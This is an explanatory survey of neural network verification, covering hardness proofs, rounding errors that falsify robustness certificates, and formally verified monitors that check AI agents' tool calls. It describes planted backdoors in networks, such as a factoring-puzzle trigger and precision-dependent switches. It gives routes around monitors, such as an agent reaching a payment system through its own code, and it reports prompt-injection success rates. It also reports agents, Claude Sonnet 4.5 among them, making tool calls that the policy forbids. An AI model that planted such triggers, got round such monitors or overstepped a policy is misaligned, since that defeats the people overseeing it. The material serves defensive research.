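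Katz and colleagues published the first proof of this result along with Reluplex, but it had two gaps. Their check that each input was close to 0 or 1 also accepted every value in between, and they gave no limit on how many digits a counterexample might need. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) fixed both. In its version of the proof, the evidence for a "yes" is a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once that list is fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, which can be solved quickly. Reachability is therefore easy to decide for any class of networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many weights they have.

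Other hard problems can be encoded in a network just as easily. One is splitting a group of people into two teams so that as many friendships as possible run between the teams, which is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). The network takes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each person and adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of friends, using two ReLUs per pair. Its highest output is the largest number of friendships that a split can separate.

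### Restrictions that do not help

A fast method for some restricted kind of network would still be valuable, so researchers have looked for restrictions that remove the difficulty. Most of them fail:

- Shallow networks with simple weights: Sälzer and Lange proved that reachability is NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard when every weight is one of only three values (one negative, one positive and zero).
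- A single input: *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that verification stays NP-hard with one input and one output. Depth makes up for the missing inputs. The function 1 − |2x − 1| folds the range from 0 to 1 in half, and applying it k times gives a zigzag with 2ᵏ straight pieces.
- Narrow layers: *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that limiting the width of a network cannot by itself make verification tractable. According to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), four neurons per layer are enough for hardness.
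- Smooth functions in place of ReLU: the problem is then at least as hard, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin note.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that verification remains hard when small random noise is added to every weight, so the hard networks are not just rare cases that depend on exact weight values. By contrast, the worst cases for the simplex method for linear programs do depend on such exact values, which is roughly why the method works well in practice. The proof turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network with four ReLUs per clause, whose highest output is exactly a third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. It is already NP-hard to distinguish formulas with a solution from formulas in which at least a tenth of the clauses fail under every assignment. The highest outputs in these two cases differ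 by at least m/30. Random noise of about 0.0005 on every weight almost never shifts the output enough to confuse them, so a verifier that was fast on the noisy networks would also solve this NP-hard problem quickly.

Verification gets easier when the number of inputs and the number of layers are both limited. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and computes a plain weighted sum on each, so a verifier can list the pieces and check them one at a time. A network with d inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each has at most about n^(L·d) pieces. For one hidden layer of 100 neurons, that is 10,000 pieces with two inputs but 10^20 with ten. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that in general no method can do much better than checking such a list, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time.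 The exponent of n in the running time has to grow with the number of inputs even if the depth is fixed, and with the depth even if the number of inputs is fixed. This fits the competition results for very large networks with only two inputs.

### Transformers and loops

The central operation of a transformer is attention. For each position in a text, attention scores every position for relevance, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the information stored at those positions.

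In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that accept or reject a text, as a spam filter does. They asked whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. Many verification questions have this form, such as whether a filter ever accepts a message with a certain flaw.

| What the transformer works with | Is there any text it accepts? |
|---|---|
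| Texts of any length, exact numbers | Undecidable |
| Texts of any length, precision that grows slowly with length | Undecidable |
| Texts up to a length limit, limit written as a row of marks | NP-complete |
| Texts up to a length limit, limit written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Texts of any length, fixed-width numbers, position codes that repeat | Solvable in NEXPTIME |
| Texts of any length, fixed-width numbers, any position codes | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

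"Undecidable" means that no algorithm, however long it runs, can answer the question correctly for every transformer. The result in the first row of the table assumes texts of unlimited length, numbers of unlimited size and precision, and attention that puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. A transformer under these assumptions can check whether a text spells out a solution to a tiling puzzle, and such puzzles can encode the run of any computer program. Deciding whether an acceptable text exists is therefore as hard as predicting whether a program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do for every program.

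NEXPTIME is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check in exponential time. A limit on text length can create such a problem, because a limit of a million tokens takes only 20 binary digits to write, but the text that serves as evidence may be a million tokens long. Fixed-width numbers have a similar effect, because they restrict what attention can distinguish. Mathematicians have proved that NEXPTIME-hard problems have no fast method, whereas for NP-hard problems this is only believed.

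Verification is decidable for every deployed model, because each has a maximum input length and uses numbers of 32 bits or fewer, so a computer could in principle try every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to try. The theorems also do not rule out incomplete verifiers.

Loops create the same difficulty in much simpler networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* considers networks with four neurons per layer that take their own output as the next input, as a controller might. Even estimating the worst output to within a fixed error is NP-hard for a small number of steps, and undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited and the arithmetic is exact.

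### Size, depth and region

Hardness results describe how verification time grows with network size, and real networks are large enough for that growth to matter. One collision-avoidance network has 300 ReLUs, which allow up to 2^300 (about 10^90) sign patterns, though at most about 10^51 can occur because the network has only five inputs. Verifiers finish in seconds because they check only a small region of inputs, where most ReLUs have a fixed sign.

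VGGNet-16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs, but the proofs for it cover only slight changes to particular photographs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that scaling beyond a few million neurons remains difficult.

Relaxation avoids the explosion of cases, but its errors grow with the size of the input region and the depth of the network. If a neuron's input ranges from −r to r, the straight-line bound is too high by r/2 at zero, so doubling the region doubles the error. Later layers magnify this error. If each layer doubles the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the total is 0.31 after five layers and 10.2 after ten, which is probably larger than any gap between the scores.

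A property of all inputs is much harder to prove than a property of a small ball of inputs, because nearly every neuron is unstable over the full range of pixel values.

Local robustness can't hold for every input. If a classifier calls one picture a dog and another a cat, we can gradually change the first into the second, and at some point the classifier will give different answers for two almost identical pictures. A specification for all inputs therefore has to require a different property, and for most tasks nobody has written one.

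Small control networks are an exception, because they have few inputs and their designers can say what must never happen. One of the competition's benchmarks covers controllers for systems described by two to six numbers, such as position and speed. A learned function labels some states safe. The specification covers every state in a bounded range and requires that safe states respect the task's constraints and that the system never moves from a safe state to an unsafe one. According to Ladner and colleagues, three tools settled all 12 instances, with six proofs and six counterexamples, but the proof for the simplified drone controller took nearly a day.

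### Hard in the worst case

NP-hardness only means that some networks are hard to verify. Training isn't designed to produce networks that encode logic puzzles, so the networks people use could be much easier to verify. Soltanalian says explicitly that the theorem is not a claim about typical trained networks.

Verifiers can often handle even networks that encode puzzles. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built a benchmark called SAT ReLU to test verifiers on problems with known answers. It uses 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of which have solutions. The formulas have up to 100 variables and the networks up to 700 ReLUs.

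In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 cases. NNV and its Python counterpart, n2v, found solutions to all 50 solvable cases but did not prove any of the other 50 unsolvable. Three other tools lost points for wrong or unsupported answers.

These results are only mildly encouraging, because specialised solvers handle random formulas of this size very quickly. Every tool would fail on much larger or more carefully chosen formulas.

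In the tests described earlier, α,β-CROWN settled nearly every check on networks trained to be provable but far fewer on small vision transformers. Nobody has a theorem that separates the easy trained networks from the hard ones, so the only way to find out whether a network can be verified is to run the verifier.

The worst case matters more when we don't trust the network's supplier. The supplier could attach a puzzle network to an ordinary classifier so that the classifier's answer changes only when part of the input encodes a solution to the puzzle. If the solution is the two prime factors of a very large number, the supplier can know it while nobody else can find it. A complete verifier or an attack that looks for counterexamples would have to factor the number to find the flaw.

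### Proofs from explanations

If a trained network works in a simple way, a proof could use that simplicity instead of treating the weights as arbitrary numbers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on tiny transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what algorithm a network has learned from its weights.

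Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer, one attention head (a single set of attention scores) and about 8,300 weights. On average, they were right on 99.92 percent of inputs. Gross and colleagues found that the models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower whole number, then copy the number that received the most attention. For 40, 39, 39 and 39, the 40 gets about 53 percent of the attention, only slightly more than the three 39s combined.

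There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can simply try them all. That is a valid proof, but a long one. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and certify less:

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat attention as a weighted average | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention scores | About 2 million | 70.2% |
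| Simplify more of the remaining steps | About 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof uses an explanation to reduce the computation needed. Because attention takes a weighted average, the network can't do worse on a mixed input than on the simpler inputs built from its parts. For the input 5, 20, 40, 12, the proof only needs to check inputs that contain the largest number (40), the last number (12) and at most one other value. The saving grows with the length of the input. By the paper's formulas, going from four numbers to ten multiplies the computation needed to try every input by about 170 billion, but multiplies the computation for the second proof by only about six.

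A certified accuracy of 95.3 percent covers every possible input, which no local robustness certificate does. But it is an average, so it does not guarantee a correct answer for any particular input. The task is also unusually well suited to verification because a correct answer has an exact definition.

The main obstacle was the part of each network that the explanation left out. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices (tables of weights), each roughly a simple pattern plus small, noise-like leftovers. In the real network the leftovers mostly cancel, but a proof can't assume this without a reason. It has to allow for the worst combination, which made the error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. In one proof, a cruder bound on the leftovers cut the certified accuracy from 63 percent to 0.0003 percent. The same growth of errors limits relaxation in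 deep networks, but here it appeared in a network with a single layer.

Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't accumulate. They suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical errors instead of the worst case. Such guarantees would not be strict proofs.

Their proofs can also be used to test explanations. When the simple pattern described the attention scores more faithfully, proofs of the same length certified a higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to measure how accurate and how simple an explanation is, and cites two later studies that use the method.

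## Errors in the verifier and in the arithmetic

A completed proof can still be wrong. A verifier is a large program and may contain bugs. Even a bug-free verifier can reach a false conclusion, because nearly all verifiers use exact real numbers to model the network, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones.

### How rounding can reverse a score

Image classifiers usually run in single precision, a format that keeps 24 significant binary digits of each number. It can store every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2²⁴). Just above that, it can store only every second one, so a computer rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216.

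Suppose class A's score is the sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 and class B's score is always 0.5. In exact arithmetic, A scores 1 and wins. In single precision, adding from left to right loses the 1 in the first step, so A scores 0 and B wins. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives A a score of 1 again. Double precision, which keeps 53 bits, gives 1 in either order.

The order of addition matters because a weighted sum in a real network can have hundreds of terms, and software splits them up in whatever way is fastest. The experiments in *No Soundness in the Real World* added neurons that compute such sums to a network that reads handwritten digits. The output of these neurons depends on the computing environment, and in some environments it makes the network answer wrongly. One altered network was right on 98.11 percent of test images in double precision and 0.11 percent in single precision.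 Another was sensitive to the order of addition. With one software library on an ordinary processor, its accuracy was 98.11 percent when it classified one image at a time and 0.11 percent when it classified ten at a time.

The researchers then ran eight verifiers on 100 images. All eight certified images on a network that fails almost completely when run in a different numerical precision. They also all missed a switch that turns on only if the software adds one particular number first or second out of 513. The second result is weaker evidence, because none of the eight environments in the study triggered the switch. The researchers argue that a verifier should cover it anyway, because working out every order a complex system might use is very hard.

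Those networks were sabotaged, but false certificates also exist for ordinary ones. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that disprove a complete verifier's robustness claims about an already trained network. A complete verifier can certify a ball of inputs that almost touches the decision boundary, so a small rounding error can make the certificate false.

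Lipschitz certificates usually understate the safe distance, so they might remain correct despite rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this on a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified and that calculates in exact fractions. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, an attack found no ordinary picture that refuted a certificate for a test image.

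Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and a matching correction to the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But near a million, single precision stores numbers only to the nearest sixteenth, and the rounding errors in the output grew about a millionfold. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. A search refuted 24 of those certificates. On two other networks altered in the same way, it refuted 204 and 370 certificates (2.5 and 7.9 percent).

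Rounding seems unlikely to matter at the usual radii for a network trained in good faith, but it matters much more if an untrusted supplier controls the weights.

### Wrong verdicts in the 2026 competition

Mistakes in the verifiers themselves are easier to see in the competition results. Ladner and colleagues list the number of "incorrect results (or missing CE)" for each tool, where CE stands for counterexample. These are four of the tools:

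| Tool | Instances solved | Incorrect or unsupported results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The count combines two kinds of penalized fault, proving a property that another tool refutes and reporting a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples made them invalid, and the tool got credit for none. Its 955 faults are therefore little evidence about whether its proofs were correct. Ladner and colleagues don't separate the two kinds of fault for NeuralSAT and nnenum, so the 94 and 58 faults counted for those tools are not counts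 of false proofs.

NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 sentence instances correctly, earning 9,630 points, but it lost 12,900 points for 86 faults and so scored zero on that benchmark.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that missed the specification by a small tolerance, because a verifier and the program that checks its answer can round differently. But a tolerance can allow a counterexample to a true specification. The two-neuron network from earlier satisfies the specification "the output is at most 2" everywhere on the square. If the checker accepts inputs up to 0.0001 outside the square, the point (1.0001, 0) counts as a counterexample, because the output there is 2.0002. One tool could then prove the property and another refute it, and both answers would count as correct under the rules.

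Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to satisfy the specification's input conditions exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the software on an ordinary processor. If the output also violates its condition exactly, the counterexample counts and refutes any tool that claimed a proof. If the output violates the condition only when the checker allows an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result can't be used against other tools. This keeps rounding from making a true property look false, although it leaves some disagreements unresolved. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds its numbers, so a borderline counterexample might pass on one system and fail on another.

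### Planted counterexamples

These rules expose a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. To address this problem, Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench, a set of networks trained to hide known counterexamples. The counterexamples have to withstand attacks because a verifier that finds one in its opening attack reports a violation and never runs its proof-constructing code, which the benchmark is meant to test. SoundnessBench revealed bugs in three well-known verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

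Kaulen and colleagues report that every SoundnessBench instance in the 2025 competition had a counterexample, so any "proved" verdict pointed to a bug. The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks, and some of its properties are apparently true, since five tools proved 14 each. α,β-CROWN also found 45 counterexamples, far more than most of its rivals, though its developers proposed the benchmark. A benchmark like this can show that a verifier is unsound but not that it is sound, because the planted cases may not trigger every bug.

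### Bounds that allow for rounding

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the example, the exact value of 16,777,216 + 1 lies between two numbers that single precision can store, so the verifier keeps the interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218. After the subtraction, the interval for A's score is 0 to 2, which contains both the exact score of 1 and the 0 that the left-to-right computer returns. Because B's score of 0.5 also falls inside this interval, the verifier returns "unknown".

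However, a verifier that subtracts before it adds the 1 gets exactly 1 and wrongly proves that A wins on the left-to-right computer. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval methods have this weakness whenever the deployed system may add in any order. If the system always uses one known order and precision, a verifier can use the same ones and its bounds hold. PyRAT uses outward rounding, but its developers claim floating-point soundness only for runs on a CPU, and the tool relies on GPUs for large networks.

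Murray instead adds an allowance for the network's rounding errors to the Lipschitz test. The method bounds the error one layer at a time. Each layer can magnify the error it receives and adds a fresh one in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The bound holds for every order of addition. The margin at the image must then be larger than

L × radius + error at the image + largest error anywhere in the ball

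There are two error terms because the Lipschitz constant L applies only to the exact network. L bounds how much the exact margin can change between the image and another point in the ball. One error term covers the difference between the rounded and exact margins at the image, and the other covers that difference at the other point.

Murray tested fully connected networks, the smallest of which has 216,000 weights. The table gives the share of test inputs certified, whether or not the network's answer was correct:

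| Data | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and used the measured difference to replace part of the worst-case error. The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. A network of the same design that reads handwritten characters lost only 1.2 percentage points.

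The method takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of up to about three minutes per network. It rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted and certified nothing on the sabotaged networks. It also certified nothing when the networks ran in 16-bit precision, where rounding errors are much larger. This is a serious limitation because large language models usually run in formats of 16 bits or fewer.

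### Proofs that a small program can check

Careful rounding doesn't help if the verifier has a bug. The remedy Philipp describes for solvers also works here. The verifier writes out its proof, and a separate program checks it. For the two-neuron network, the proof could consist of the three finished cases and the bounding formula for each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover the square and that each formula stays below 2.5. It would not need the code that decides where to split and which slopes to use, which makes up most of a verifier's complicated code.

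The main drawback of producing proofs is their size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that proofs from the verifier Marabou grow with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. The simplified drone controller described earlier needed 1.1 billion cases. If each case took a kilobyte to record, the proof would be about a terabyte. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes ways to shrink such proofs, mainly by removing intermediate results that the final argument doesn't use.

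*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a solver for true-or-false formulas that writes out its own proofs. The tool's proofs are in a standard format, so an independent program can check them. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's original checker is part of Marabou itself, which makes it less independent. PICID produced valid proofs in the vast majority of tests and was significantly faster than earlier tools with comparable proofs. A proof that one case is impossible also shows which assumptions caused the contradiction, so PICID can skip other cases that share those assumptions.

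Most verifiers are still designed mainly for speed. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Even a checked proof applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so it would not have exposed the hidden switches.

### Certifiers proved correct

Proof assistants, such as Rocq and Lean, are programs in which people write proofs that a small core checks. In principle, someone could use one to prove that an entire verifier is sound. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as close to infeasible for a mature verifier, a complex library that runs on several platforms. A proof checker is much smaller, and the paper reports the first one for neural networks that has itself been proved correct.

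Lipschitz certifiers are also small enough to verify formally. The certifier by Tobler and colleagues handles networks with eight to twelve hidden layers of 128 to 512 neurons. Because it calculates in exact fractions, it needs tens of hours to bound how much the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network can magnify a change in its input. Murray does the calculation in double precision, tracks the rounding errors, and finishes the whole network in 19.5 seconds. Murray also proved in Rocq that the computed bound is never too small.

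The verified program by Tobler and colleagues issued the false certificates described above because its proof of correctness assumes that the network runs on exact numbers. Murray's theory includes rounding, but the program that applies it is about 2,000 lines of Python that nobody has formally verified. Murray tested the program's exact-arithmetic part on three networks, where it gave the same results as the verified program, but did not prove it correct.

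### What remains in the trusted base

Even if someone closed this gap with a verified certifier that allows for rounding, the certificate would still depend on the model file, the runtime (the software that executes the network) and the hardware.

The certificate applies to the weights in the file that the certifier read. Developers often round the weights before deployment to save memory, which produces a different network. The certifier also has to read the specification correctly. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's old specification format had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. The 2026 version of the format has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers.

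The runtime has to round numbers the way the proof assumes. Murray ran the networks one operation at a time instead of using TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, because TensorFlow replaces the very smallest numbers with zero. Murray's theory also leaves out operations that a chip fuses into one step and routines written for particular hardware, which are both common on the processors that run large networks. Updating the library or moving to another processor can therefore invalidate a certificate even if the weights are unchanged.

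## Checking an agent's actions before they run

Proofs about a network get harder as the network grows, and they can fail when its hardware rounds numbers differently than the proof assumes. A proof about the software around the network avoids both problems. One part of that software, the monitor, checks every tool call the model writes before it runs and refuses any call that violates its policy, a formal statement of which tool calls may run in which circumstances.

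### One refund, step by step

A monitor handles a tool call in four steps:

1. The model writes the call, such as a refund of 80 on a particular order.
2. Trusted code gathers the facts that the policy needs from places the model can't write to, such as the order database, the login system and a log of earlier calls.
3. A small program, the evaluator, applies the policy to the call and the facts. The answer is "allow" or "refuse".
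4. After "allow", the monitor enters the call in its log and then runs it. After "refuse", the tool never receives the call, and the model gets an error message.

Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds under four rules. The order must belong to the logged-in customer. The amount must not exceed what the customer paid. The customer must have confirmed this exact refund by pressing a button. The log must contain no earlier refund for the same order. One customer has two orders, a kettle and a lamp, each costing 80, and wants to return the kettle.

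| Proposed call | Deciding fact | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| refund(kettle, 120) | The customer paid 80 | Refuse |
| refund(kettle, 80) | The customer has not confirmed | Refuse |
| refund(kettle, 80) | The customer has pressed the button | Allow |
| refund(kettle, 80) again | The log contains a refund for the kettle | Refuse |

These rules guarantee that the agent never refunds more than 80 for the kettle. The refunded total starts at zero. A refund runs only if the log contains no earlier one and the amount is at most 80, so the first refund brings the total to at most 80, and its log entry blocks any others. The 80 limit is an invariant, a condition that stays true after every permitted step, so it holds for conversations of any length.

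Because the argument doesn't depend on the model, it holds for a model of any size, including one that makes mistakes, one that an attacker has tricked, and whatever model the shop installs next year.

Suppose the agent mixes up the orders and proposes refund(lamp, 80). The screen shows the lamp's order number, but the customer presses the button without checking it. The lamp belongs to the customer, cost 80, and has not been refunded before, so all four rules hold and the monitor allows the refund. The shop could catch this mistake with a fifth rule that the warehouse must have received the item, which trusted code can look up. The monitor still couldn't check which order the customer had in mind, because no database records that.

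### LeanGuard

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, describe a monitor of this kind with a formal proof behind it. They write the policies in Lean, the proof assistant, which can also run them as programs. A policy contains three kinds of rule:

- A permit puts a call into an authorised class. Without a permit that applies, the monitor refuses the call.
- A requirement is a further condition that must hold. The four refund rules are requirements.
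- A forbid blocks a call outright, whatever permits it has.

The decision combines them:

allow = at least one permit holds, and every requirement holds, and no forbid holds, and no rule produced an error

The last condition covers missing evidence. LeanGuard treats a missing or malformed value as an error, and any error means refusal. Suppose a refund requires that the order is not flagged as fraudulent, and the flag is missing from the record. Without this rule, a carelessly written program might treat the missing flag as "false", conclude that the order is not flagged, and allow the refund.

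Many rules depend on earlier events, so the policy language has three operators that check the log. ONCE holds if a matching event has ever occurred, such as the agent looking up this order. PREVIOUS holds if the most recent relevant event matches. SINCE holds if a condition has stayed true since an earlier event, such as the customer being logged in ever since they proved their identity. A rule can limit each operator to a time window, or to events about the same customer, conversation or order.

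The log must also handle calls whose outcome is unknown. If the payment system times out during a refund, the agent can't tell whether the money was sent, and a second attempt might pay twice. LeanGuard therefore records a reservation before it runs the call, and the reservation alone blocks a repeat. As a result, a refund that actually failed stays blocked until someone resolves it.

Sankar and colleagues prove that for every policy and every possible log, the evaluator, the program that makes the decisions, returns true exactly when the policy holds under a mathematical definition of the policy language. That definition uses temporal logic, the standard logic for statements about time. Lean already had a library for this logic, with operators such as "eventually" that move forward along a sequence of states. The proof lists the log from newest to oldest, so moving forward along the list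 means going back in time, and "once in the past" becomes "eventually". Lean checks the proof when someone builds the policy, so nothing is left to prove while the agent is running.

Under the resulting theorem, any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy. This protects the shop only if two conditions outside the theorem also hold.

The monitor needs accurate facts. If the database wrongly records that a customer paid 800, the monitor will apply its rules correctly and allow a refund of 120 based on that error. Confirmations are the hardest facts to get right. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to the exact call, its arguments and the state of the data at the time, and lets it count only once. But the theorem assumes that the confirmation record is correct. If another program has to decide whether "yeah, go on then" in a chat meant yes, the theorem doesn't protect against that program's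 mistakes.

Every consequential call must also pass through the monitor. An agent that can reach the payment system by another route, for example by running its own code, can issue refunds that the monitor never checks.

### What the protection costs

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer and the agent must follow a written policy. Five versions of the open model Qwen, with 0.8 to 27 billion weights, each attempted 278 tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The formal policies contained 45 rules and 583 lines of Lean.

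Without a monitor, the agents made at least 33 data-changing calls that the formal policy forbids. The true number is probably higher, because a replay of the conversations can't show whether the customer had consented. With LeanGuard, no forbidden call ran. The theorem guarantees this, so the task completion rates are more informative. The agents completed 72.7 percent of tasks without the monitor, 68.9 percent when it only refused calls, and 70.9 percent when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The difference between 72.7 and 70.9 percent could be chance. Agents that got only a refusal often repeated the same call.

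Lean can sometimes find the correction itself. Of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, a search found an alternative for 88 and proved that the policy permits it, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 of those cases, the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran this search afterwards, so the agents never saw the corrections.

A language model also judged every conversation, to find violations of the written policy that the formal one might miss. It flagged 9.7 percent of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5 percent with LeanGuard and its hints. Some of these flags were the judge's errors, but the formal policy had no rule for 34 of the 97 calls it flagged under LeanGuard with hints.

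The other test used DTap, a platform with simulated company applications and scripted attacks. In a direct attack, the attacker instructs the agent, while in an indirect one, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent and of indirect ones from 22.3 to 3.8 percent. But the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent.

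| Application | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with LeanGuard | Direct attacks that succeeded, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Phone company | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Medical records | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0% | 64.3% → 0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0% | 35.6% → 0% |

Ordinary tasks failed because of the permissions in this test. The DTap policy requires a grant for everything a call does, and the test sessions held grants to read data but none to change it. The monitor therefore refused every booking, trade, case note and email, whether a customer or an attacker had asked for it. Agents completed 1,918 ordinary tasks without the monitor but not with it. In 992 of these, the monitor first intervened by refusing to register a patient, and in 810 by refusing some other change that had no grant or approval.

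The zeros for travel and finance are weak evidence of how well a monitor separates attacks from legitimate work. The phone company is the fairest case, because its ordinary tasks rarely change any data. A policy that allowed legitimate bookings would let the agent complete more tasks, but it would probably also let some attacks through, and this test doesn't measure how many.

In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's replies, which no check on tool calls can stop. Examples include a misstated bill, a manipulated diagnosis and a request for passport details under a false pretext.

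LeanGuard also refuses calls whose effect it can't determine. Nearly half of these calls were general shell commands, which can do almost anything. A policy is much easier to write for an agent with a fixed list of narrow tools than for one that can run any shell command.

### Rules enforced while the model writes

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which applies its rules while the model is writing. One rule lets the agent look up an order only if it has already called the tool that identifies a customer by email and that customer owns the order. When the model completes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the history and uses a solver to check whether the history can still satisfy the rules. If it can't, Agent-C discards the text back to the start of the tool's name and has the model write a different call. This requires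 the model's probabilities for each token. With commercial models that don't reveal them, Agent-C discards the whole call and asks the model again.

Agent-C also accepts rules about the future, such as "after opening a file, the agent must close it". A monitor can't enforce such a rule by refusing calls, because refusing calls can't make the model close the file. Agent-C can only check at each step that the rule can still be satisfied, and if the model stops with the file open, the session ends with an error. Its theorem that every session obeys the rules covers only sessions that end without that error.

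In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, which the shop's written policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the policy in its instructions but still tried to issue the refund. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

### Policies written as verified code

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the monitor's code. The model turns a plain-English request into a Python policy function and a set of conditions that must be true before and after the function runs. It asks the user about ambiguities and tests the function. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, then tries to prove that the function meets its conditions, and failed proofs go back to the model for another attempt.

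The proof covers the function but not its inputs. While the agent runs, another language model extracts those inputs from the agent's text. If it misreads a refund of 120 as 12, the verified function allows the refund. LeanGuard avoids this problem because it takes the arguments directly from the structured tool call.

The attack results also provide little evidence about the value of the proof. On one benchmark, VeriGuard cut the average attack success rate from about 52 percent to zero, but so did asking a language model whether each action complied with the policy. In a test that added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before the formal verification step. VeriGuard's advantage was that it left more tasks intact, 63.3 percent compared with 40.2 percent for the language-model judge.

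A monitor's response to a violation also affects how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes. Ending the task stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. When the monitor instead told the agent which rule it had broken and let it plan again, the agent completed 62.1 percent of tasks, but 11.9 percent of attacks succeeded. Also blocking the offending tool call stopped every attack without lowering the completion rate.

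### Rules compiled from a rulebook

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns a company's written policy into rules using as little formal machinery as possible. Its compiler splits the document into clauses, and a language model turns each clause into candidate rules, choosing from a fixed list of conditions that a person has prepared. The model does this five times. Simple checks, which need no solver or second model, compare each candidate with the descriptions of the agent's tools. The compiler then keeps only the rules that a majority of the runs agree on.

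Of the 79 candidate rules for the airline, 29 could not have worked as written, and neither could 7 of the 53 for the shop. The shop's policy says to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past that step. LeanGuard's theorem would still hold for such a rule, because the monitor would allow no calls and therefore none that violate the policy.

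These four results come from different tests, so they don't rank the systems:

| System and test | What the test measured | Without → with | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, GPT-5 | Conformance with the policy | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |
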